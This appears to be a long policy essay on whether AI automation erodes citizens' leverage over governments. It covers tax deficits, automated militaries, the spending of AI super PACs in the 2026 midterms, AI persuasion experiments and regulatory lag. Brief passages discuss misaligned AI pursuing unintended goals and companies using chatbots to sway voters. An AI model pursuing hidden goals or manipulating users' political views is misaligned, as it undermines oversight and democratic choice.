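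The deficit also depends on who owns the machines and where their income is taxed. If foreign investors pay for all the new capital and owe tax only in their home countries, the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added whether or not services expand. If the country where the machines operate can tax the income, the deficit rises by 0.8% with expanding services and 0.2% with fixed ones. A European country that rents most of its AI from American companies could therefore automate without collecting much of the tax revenue.

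Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and their model leaves out some factors that could change the results. They assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so the model includes no spending on unemployment benefits. They also assume that businesses can get as much capital as they want. With a fixed amount of capital, wages fall by 9 to 10% instead of rising by 2.8%, though the effects on the deficit don't change direction. If pensions and other cash benefits rose only in line with wages or prices, they would shrink as a share of the economy by enough to outweigh the rise in the deficit.

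In all of these scenarios, the government still depends on taxing workers. At the model's tax rates, labour taxes provide about 67% of the combined revenue from labour and capital taxes before automation and about 63% after it. Labour's share of income would have to fall from 52% to about 35% for capital taxes to provide half of that revenue. At the historical pace, this would take more than 80 years, although AI could reduce labour's share much faster than anything in the historical data.

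A government with a growing deficit also has to ask somebody for more money, which may give taxpayers more leverage for a while. The rentier-state comparison fits a later stage, when taxes on AI profits alone would fund the government. On this evidence, no large democracy is close to that stage.

### Soldiers, police and officials

A state that wanted to do without citizens as soldiers would have to automate supply, repair and the holding of territory as well as the shooting. Both armies in the war in Ukraine came to rely on drones but still struggled to find enough soldiers, because drones need pilots, technicians and drivers, and people have to occupy the trenches. Governments still act as if they need human troops. In January 2026 Germany brought in a new military service law that obliges 18-year-old men to fill in a questionnaire about their willingness to serve, because its army wants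 more people.

Automation may remove soldiers' power to refuse orders before it removes the need for soldiers. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the elite units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but the leadership replaced him, and the army opened fire two weeks later.

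An illegal order is much more likely to be stopped if many people have to carry it out. Suppose an operation needs 100 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If automation reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real people influence one another, and a commander can often replace someone who refuses, so the true numbers would be less extreme. Still, cutting the number of people involved could remove most of this check on the state, even with a human in charge of every weapon.

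Civil servants can lose their leverage over the state through technology much simpler than AI. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, a computer program compared welfare payments with people's averaged annual income and sent debt notices that staff would previously have checked. The averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Some staff warned their managers, but the program could send notices without their agreement. The government claimed unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. It conceded a court case in 2019 and later repaid the money.

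Robodebt partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Removing officials' judgment allowed the state to harm citizens on a scale that individual clerks would have found hard to match. But the courts still worked and the government obeyed them, which counts against the argument. Robodebt was also only one program in one department. In 2026, courts, police forces and ministries still have people at every level who can refuse an order. Many of them now use AI to search, summarise and draft, though, and an official who relies on an AI summary of a case may never see a reason to refuse.

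### Does revolt become more likely, or hopeless?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain from a revolt if θ > μ, where θ is the elite's share of income and μ is the share of output that the revolt destroys. Automation probably raises θ. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, capital income grows by 23% and wages by 2.8%. If a small group owns most of the capital, the poor have more to gain from taking it.

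Automation could raise or lower μ. Data centres and chip factories are easy to wreck and hard to rebuild, and their owners might be able to disable them remotely. But an automated factory keeps running while its former workers protest in the streets, and it might run just as well under new owners.

The condition also takes it for granted that the revolt succeeds. Let q be the chance of success, and suppose that rebels who fail end up with nothing. Revolt then pays if q(1 − μ) > 1 − θ, or

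q > (1 − θ) / (1 − μ)

| Invented case | θ | μ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 67% |
| The elite takes more | 0.9 | 0.4 | 17% |
| The elite takes more, and revolt destroys more | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% |

Greater inequality makes people willing to revolt at much worse odds of success. But if automated surveillance and policing cut the chance of success to 5%, revolt would not be worthwhile in any of these cases. The outcome depends on whether automation reaches the economy or the police first. A country might become less stable if it automated its offices while its police remained human and underpaid, but if it automated its police first, it could become very unequal without unrest.

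An elite might also be able to prevent a revolt cheaply, without giving anyone the vote. Suppose automation triples average income from $10,000 to $30,000 while the elite's share rises from 60% to 90%. The poor, who are 90% of the population, would see their average income fall from $4,444 to $3,333. The elite could make up the difference with less than 4% of its income, and it could stop paying once the poor were no longer a threat.

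### Does power leave everyone, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees with much of this but disputes who ends up without power. He points out that if AI does all the work, the income it produces goes to the people who own it, and they can use AI to invest their money and advise them. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

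A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies with the example of the British monarchy. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how much it collects or who spends it. Owners and presidents might similarly keep their titles while AI-run institutions made the decisions. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded one and later drove another out. If today's leaders would also fight for their power, the process would look less like a slow drift than like the sudden takeovers that *Gradual Disempowerment* set out to avoid.

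Davidson's objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but he accepts almost all of the argument that citizens would lose leverage over the state. He agrees that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. It would make little difference to citizens outside that group whether a president or an AI system ignored them.

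He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better AI to help. This is a good reason not to panic, but people would have to use their leverage to obtain a remedy, and they might have much less of it by the time the problem was obvious to everyone.

### Did most people ever have control?

A government that needs its citizens can treat them only so badly without damaging itself. A commenter on Davidson's essay makes this point about terrible governments, which have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their populations, since they needed them. Automation could weaken this protection even if, as a sceptic could say, most citizens already have little control over their governments. Voters and strikers do rarely get to choose a policy, but being needed still gives them this more modest leverage.

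Even this limit has failed at times. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, most of them peasants whose harvests the state depended on. The government took their grain anyway, although the disaster did force it to change course. So leverage from work is less reliable than the argument for gradual disempowerment implies, and citizens would lose less if automation removed it. They would still lose something that has often protected people without a vote.

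### Pensioners, shareholders and old institutions

People without jobs would still have their votes, and pensioners show how valuable votes can be. They have little labour to withhold, yet governments in rich democracies pay them large sums and are very reluctant to cut their benefits. This is the best present-day evidence that a group can do well without labour leverage.

The example of pensioners doesn't quite settle whether automation would remove citizens' leverage, because pensioners live among workers who have parents to support and expect to grow old themselves. A government that cut pensions would anger people whose work it needs. If automation left nobody working, citizens would have no such allies.

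Assets would help fewer people than votes. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of US households owns only about 1% of the stock held by households. One reply to Davidson adds that savings are a riskier protection than a job. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect her property.

Finally, institutions may outlast the conditions that created them. Conscription is a good test, because rulers' need for soldiers is one of the main explanations for the spread of the vote. The United States ended the draft in 1973, France phased out conscription by 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted, and hardly anyone suggested doing so. If voting rights had still depended on military service, we would expect at least one government to have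 tried.

These countries stopped depending on conscription but still needed their former conscripts to work, pay taxes and staff the offices of the state, so we can't infer from their experience what would happen if all of these needs faded within a few decades. Some of these needs did fade in the oil states, but most of those states had never been democracies.

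## Do elections still constrain those in power?

Men in France and Germany kept the vote after their governments stopped conscripting them. When a government no longer needs its citizens, how well the vote protects them depends on what they can make politicians do by voting.

Voters choose who holds office, but only from candidates whom others have recruited and funded, and they may not know what those candidates would do. Before the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and cryptocurrency groups ran ads that focused on opposing the Trump administration and supporting liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to the groups' industries, according to Fortune (2026). Democratic voters could not tell from such ads what the sponsors hoped to gain.

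Voters can also punish. Suppose a legislator values another term at V, a company offers her something worth g for a favour, and the favour would lower her chance of re-election by d. She does best to refuse if

dV > g

Suppose a company makes a politician an offer in return for a favour. If another term is worth ten times the offer to her, refusing is in her interest only if the favour would lower her chance of re-election by more than ten percentage points. Few favours would, because voters have only one vote to cover every issue, and in a safe seat even a large group of angry voters cannot remove her. If the company can pay for enough advertising, the deal may even raise her chance of re-election, because the ads could win her more votes than the favour loses.

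Elections also affect the agenda, since politicians study the results for signs of what voters care about. But a result does not show which issues decided it, so the winners can claim a mandate on almost any of them. And if no candidate raises an issue, voters cannot express a view on it through their choice of candidate.

### Whose wishes become policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how closely US policy follows public opinion. They collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it.

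Middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well on its own. But when Gilens and Page included middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups in one statistical model, the influence of middle-income citizens almost disappeared, while the other two groups kept a substantial influence. The government adopted about 18% of changes that one in five affluent people supported and about 45% of those that four in five supported, so existing policy usually remained in place even when a large majority of affluent people wanted change.

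Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%). A fair coin tossed 185 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

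Gilens replied that many of those disagreements were tiny, such as 51% support in one group and 49% in the other. In his analysis, middle-income opinion had almost no relationship with policy when the groups differed by at least ten percentage points. He and Page also argued that people who get their way only when richer people agree with them are lucky rather than influential.

The critics' count is good evidence that ordinary Americans do not lose nearly every disagreement, but it does not show that their opinions cause policy. The original study likewise did not prove that the affluent control policy. Both sides also rely on proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, so neither can detect influence that keeps a proposal off the agenda.

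### Two rival networks of AI money

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a useful test because many voters wanted stricter rules on AI and a well-funded part of the industry did not. Two networks of super PACs spent on opposite sides. The figures below come from an early count in NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
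| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz's founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Neither total is final. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, and the $63 million is Public First's own figure. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. The higher figures may include state races and costs other than ads about congressional candidates, but this needs checking against the committees' later filings.

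Anthropic's own money further complicates the comparison. The company announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

A committee can achieve a high win rate without changing any result, so Leading the Future's rate of 85%, against Public First's 59%, does not show that its spending was more effective. A committee that backed 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning and eight with a 50% chance would expect about 43 wins out of 48 even if its money made no difference. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election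 races.

The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the safe races from the competitive ones and got slightly different totals. By her count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

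Money spent in a safe seat may still win a legislator's attention or discourage her from supporting regulation, but candidates who benefit from such spending do not always side with the funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

A group that enters closer races should expect to lose more of them, so Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it spent its money badly either. Its winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and will serve in the U.S. House.

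### Two expensive defeats

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined amount at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures.

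Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so his defeat is weaker evidence of what AI money can do than people often claim. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not reject regulation by choosing him. The attacks may have cost Bores votes and may have made other legislators more cautious. They also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted safety rules as "far from silenced" after the day's primaries.

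In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Reports of how much AI groups spent on Graham differ, mainly because they count different committees:

- Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives over $2 million, but only for American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm.
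- UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* adds the spending of Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC.
- Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future, acting through two campaign arms.
- NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million for the whole network, which may be an earlier count.

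The best-supported figure is therefore $4.8 million for the two committees together. Graham still lost despite this support, with 46.5% of the vote, but her defeat doesn't show that AI money drove voters away. Party seems to have mattered more than either network's money, since Democrats did well across the country and most Republicans in the closest races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them.

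Much larger spending also failed. According to Miller and colleagues, Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

### What voters thought of AI

Polls taken around the election seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

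The two results are compatible if NBC's voters rated data centres on their own while Cygnal's had to choose between issues. A voter can strongly oppose a data centre and still care more about the cost of living. Cygnal's respondents also placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their area.

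In the same survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked were campaigning against them. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

Election results were much easier to interpret when voters could decide directly about data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with measures including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, possibly because it used a different list.

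These votes had force because a data centre needs land, power and permission from someone with authority over the site. Voters also decided one question at a time, so they didn't have to weigh data centres against abortion or taxes. But the places that voted were not a random sample, since somebody there had cared enough to get a measure onto the ballot. A company can also build in the next county, and banning a building doesn't change how the company tests its models.

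Some politicians had changed their positions before anyone voted. Texas governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause was "in name only". His reversal is probably better evidence of voters' power than his defeat, which had many possible causes.

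### Stopping a law is easier than passing one

Voters may not get the law they want even if their preferred candidates win. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Opponents only have to stop it at one of these points. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded his opponents that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

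The Democrats' victory therefore doesn't guarantee strict federal rules on AI, and Trump can veto any that pass. A group that opposes a new law can lose many elections and still block it by keeping a few dozen allies in the Senate. This is one reason for such a group to give money to senators in safe seats, who will probably still be in office when a bill comes up.

The same obstacles protect existing state laws, because companies that want Congress to preempt those laws normally need 60 Senate votes too. While Congress is deadlocked, the country has neither a single set of rules for companies nor national safeguards for the public.

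Committee chairs in the new majorities can summon executives, demand documents and hold hearings without the president's approval. Senator Ed Markey has already promised to send the companies many subpoenas. Hearings can uncover evidence that voters, courts and state legislatures then use, though they cannot impose a duty on a company.

### Can AI change what voters want?

Elections protect people less if those in power can cheaply change what voters think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

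The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional fundraisers. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI, they narrowed the gap, but the AI was still more persuasive.

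The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner had told them something false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group. The fundraisers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years.

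Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation.

As a rough calculation, suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and a campaign gets 5% of them to spend 14 minutes chatting with its AI. If each point of agreement became a point of vote share among those people, which is generous, the campaign would gain about 1,900 votes in an election held that day but only 285 in one held several months later. It would therefore do best to hold the conversations just before the vote. Human canvassers would need 3,500 hours to hold the same 15,000 conversations, which would cost £490,000 at the £140 an hour that the fundraisers received.

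The main difficulty for campaigns would be getting people to talk. The participants were paid volunteers, but most voters would ignore an unsolicited invitation to discuss tax policy for 15 minutes. Rival campaigns could also use the same models and cancel out some of each other's gains.

AI companies already have an audience because hundreds of millions of people talk to their chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies could sway an election by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. A company could do this during an election about its own regulation, and would have to report the conversations as campaign spending only if election law treated them that way.

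Ballot measures may be especially exposed. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI could draft a legally sound measure in seconds, find likely signatories and fake a mass movement with invented supporters. The cost of lawyers and organisers used to keep most proposals off the ballot. His main example is a fictional campaign in 2029, which illustrates the danger but not its likelihood. He proposes a compulsory delay between a measure's qualification and the vote. Persuasion faded in the experiments, which gives this idea some support, but a campaign could still start again in the final week.

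### Decisions that voters never see

Voters can punish a decision only if they know about it and know who made it. Both are harder to know when software carries out policy. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Texas shut down its automatic permit system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some data centre permits, despite Governor Abbott's promise to stop. Public Citizen could discover this because it was watching and permits leave a public record. Software that ranks benefit claims for investigation may leave no such record, and a newly elected minister might not know that it needed changing.

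Decisions can also move out of government. A chatbot's developer decides how the chatbot answers a tenant who asks whether to fight an eviction, and that choice may affect more tenants than a city's housing office does. A legislature could overrule the developer, but it would first have to know what advice the chatbot gives. Researchers can test a chatbot with thousands of questions, though the developer may change the chatbot's behaviour the next day. Tenants can switch to another chatbot, but they may not know whether its advice is any better.

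AI agents could also help citizens monitor the government. The citizen in the earlier example would not spend an evening opposing a rule for an expected gain of 50 cents, but she might pay 10 cents for an agent to read the draft and write a useful objection. Agents could compare a legislator's votes with her promises, or find the other households affected by a planning decision and help them act together.

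Companies would have agents too, and could submit far more comments than officials can read. It also matters who controls the citizen's agent. If she chose it and can easily replace it, it has to serve her reasonably well, but an agent that comes with her phone may quietly favour the phone company. People may come to trust an AI companion after months of friendly conversation, and the company that runs it could exploit that trust more effectively than an advertiser could.

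The case for using AI agents is strongest where they help people understand or challenge a decision. It is much weaker where agents would negotiate or vote on people's behalf, even if they predicted their users' wishes accurately. People sometimes change their minds when they have to justify themselves to those who disagree, and they would miss that chance if their agents did the arguing. The losing side would also have to accept a result it could not check, whereas it can ask for a recount after an ordinary election.

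## Why does law fall behind technology?

Even if voters elect the legislature they want, its laws may soon fall behind technology, which is known as the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that the gap is growing because technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down.

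His evidence that technology is accelerating includes growth curves, such as the falling cost of DNA sequencing. The evidence that law is slowing is weaker. Much of it is individual cases and expert opinions, and researchers still dispute how much US rule-making has slowed.

One of his cases is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. It bans any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Scientists then thought that carcinogens were rare, but later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996, but the clause still covers other additives. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration had to ban a red dye under the clause because it causes cancer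 in male rats, although the agency says the mechanism does not occur in humans.

### Cheap to change, hard to judge

Congress might have written a better clause if it had waited for more research, but waiting creates a problem of its own. David Collingridge of Aston University described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

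Leaded petrol shows how law can fall behind technology. American companies began selling it in 1923, and five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning the next year. A government committee studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, which the industry then largely paid for. By the 1970s, when studies were showing that even low levels of lead could harm children, oil companies and carmakers had designed their refineries and engines around leaded fuel. The United States took another two decades to phase it out for road vehicles.

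According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a government needs technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to control a risk. Political support for controlling a technology is especially hard to find once it is widespread, because its makers have money to defend it and its users do not want to lose it.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, and he advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* connects his work with incrementalism, the policy of proceeding in small steps. Some AI is easy to correct. A developer can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas rebuilding a refinery takes years. But nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a hospital that has replaced its medical typists with AI cannot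 easily rehire them.

### Three causes of delay

A rule can be late because officials know too little, because the procedure is slow, or because someone who benefits from the delay is blocking it.

Procedure alone can take years. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) puts the average time to make a US federal rule at four years. The figure comes from a 2009 Government Accountability Office report that examined 16 rules, which took between one year and nearly 14. Sixteen rules are too few for a reliable average, but the range shows that the formal steps alone do not determine how long a rule takes.

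Suppose a regulator needs two years to establish that a product is dangerous, four years to write a rule and three more to get it past opponents in the legislature and the courts. Writing the rule in half the time would reduce the total from nine years to seven, but the regulator would still need two years to establish the danger and three to overcome the opposition.

The Delaney Clause stayed in force mainly for political reasons. Scientists had the information and the agencies were willing to act, but Congress had to change the law, and few legislators probably wanted to vote to allow carcinogens in food. National rules on AI face a similar obstacle. Members of Congress have drafted bills, but opponents can block them with 41 votes in the Senate.

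Slow procedure and political blocking often overlap. US agencies must respond to significant objections in public comments on a proposed rule, which stops officials from ignoring evidence. Cohen and colleagues describe how companies also use their comments to prepare lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one such objection properly. A shorter procedure would give companies fewer grounds for such lawsuits, but it would also give small consumer groups less time to object.

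### How much can change between reviews?

Regular reviews can stop a rule from falling too far behind. If a capability doubles every d months, then in t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon range from about four to seven months. The gap between reviews matters a great deal at either rate.

| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
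|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 years | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

Frequent reviews achieve little unless rules can also be changed quickly. If officials review a rule every six months but need two years to amend it, the rule can be two and a half years out of date. At the faster rate, the capability would grow 181-fold in that time.

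The larger numbers in the table are projections that may well be wrong. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and 512 times 16 hours is about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. Nobody has tested AI on a large set of tasks that long. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If capability doubled every five months instead of every four, it would grow 147-fold in three years instead of 512-fold. Growth could slow if companies ran short of money or chips, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

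Even an accurate forecast of AI's capabilities would not be enough to predict harm, which also depends on how much people misuse AI and how well others defend against it. Suppose criminals send a million fraudulent messages a month, one in a thousand succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500. Monthly losses are $500,000. If better AI triples the success rate but banks learn to stop two-thirds of the payments, losses stay the same. If the AI does not improve but the criminals send ten times as many messages, losses rise to $5 million.

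A regulator who looked only at scores on AI capability tests would misjudge both cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm through simple averaging, which no such test would have detected.

### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI broadly, to cover techniques that nobody had invented yet, and sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would be high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face hardly any.

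OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model behind it could write a poem, summarise a patient's notes or rank job applicants, so it did not belong in any one category. The final version of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, whose developers have duties whatever people use the models for. Developers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

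In *Adaptive regulation*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) concludes from this that broad wording can cover new versions of a familiar technology but cannot rescue a law whose basic categories no longer fit. He adds that the EU was able to redesign the Act only because it had not yet passed it. Slow legislation, usually part of the problem, helped in this case.

The final Act still sorts AI systems by purpose and adds a second set of rules for general-purpose models, so Schrepel goes too far in describing the change as replacing the Act's architecture. ChatGPT was also less of a surprise than his account implies, because EU governments had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before its release. Some officials already knew enough to see the gap in the rules, and ChatGPT made closing it a political priority.

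### An audit of eight EU laws

Schrepel also examined how well the EU's digital laws could cope with the next such change. He assessed eight laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 criteria in four groups. Besides the AI Act, the laws cover the market power of large platforms, online content, data sharing (two laws), the computer systems of financial firms, chips, and the security of digital products. The counts below come mostly from his shorter version, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025).

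| Dimension | What he looked for | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects, quickly and in a form that software can process | About 75% of the laws require data collection; only one requires real-time data, and only from very large platforms |
| Triggers | Review dates, and measurable conditions for starting a review | Nearly all set review dates, usually three to five years apart; two of the eight define indicators |
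| Adaptation | Which parts can change, how, and in which direction | The Commission can change many details itself; core definitions need new legislation |
| Learning | A body with the job of proposing changes, and others who can start a revision | The AI Act is the main exception to a lack of such bodies; only the Commission can start a revision, under all eight |

The Commission changes details partly through delegated acts, which amend non-essential parts of a law under powers the law itself grants. For example, it can raise or lower the AI Act's computing threshold this way.

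The AI Act has more of these features than most of the other laws. The Commission must review the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and much of the rest every four years. A board of national representatives can recommend amendments, and an advisory forum provides technical expertise. Technological developments are also a reason for revision under the Act, but the Commission decides whether a development is important enough.

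*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), citing Schrepel, calls the AI Act potentially one of the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. But Schrepel himself calls both its annual and its four-yearly reviews "glacial".

The audit usefully lists what the laws allow, but it doesn't measure what officials do with them. A compulsory review can produce a report that everybody ignores. A law can also change without any special mechanism, as when the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties through ordinary legislation.

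Some of the criteria are poor measures of the individual laws. Under the EU treaties, only the Commission can normally propose legislation, so almost any EU law would do badly on the criterion of who can start a revision. Schrepel also finds that six of the laws put no limit on what an amendment may change. He treats this as a strength in the longer article, but legislators can amend any ordinary law. In the shorter version, he stresses that amending these six takes years and describes their technical standards as frozen. If the same feature can count for or against a law, his overall assessment depends heavily on his judgment.

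He compares the eight laws only with one another, so the audit cannot show whether they are more rigid than older laws or laws elsewhere. It also does not test whether adaptable laws protect people better.

### Could broad principles and courts do the job?

A law might need less revision if it set out principles instead of detailed rules. A rule might limit drones to 25 kilograms, while a principle would forbid anyone to fly a drone that puts people at unreasonable risk. The principle would also cover drones that nobody has designed yet.

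Ruth Carter and Marchant assess principles-based regulation in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), using financial regulation as their example. Regulators can use principles to respond to new practices at lower cost, but companies may not know what a principle requires of them, and principles can harden into something like rules. The regulator also needs more information and cooperation from companies. This is a serious drawback in AI, where companies already control most of the information.

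The draft AI Act defined AI broadly, but its strictest requirements depended on a list of specific uses, so the Act's redesign is not a fair test of regulation by general principles. A general duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model would have applied to ChatGPT from its first day, though OpenAI might have struggled to work out what the duty required in practice.

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) proposes relying mainly on courts, which have long applied standards such as negligence to new products. If a chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood about someone, a court can ask whether the company was at fault, much as it would with a newspaper. Courts hear cases all year, and lawsuits can reveal facts that legislators could not have predicted.

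Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts are sometimes slow. In 2001 a US appeals court judging Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier complained that six years was an eternity in the computer industry. More fundamentally, courts usually act only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. If a million people lose $5 each, few will go to court unless a lawyer can combine their claims. The threat of damages also deters a company less when the harm is greater than it could pay. A company worth $10 billion that caused $100 billion of damage would leave its victims with at least nine-tenths of the cost.

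### When should legislators wait?

Dickinson and Frazier also believe that legislators are far more likely to do harm by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Laws that impose duties on models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, for example, may soon apply to many more models than legislators intended. If legislators do act, they should include safeguards such as an expiry date.

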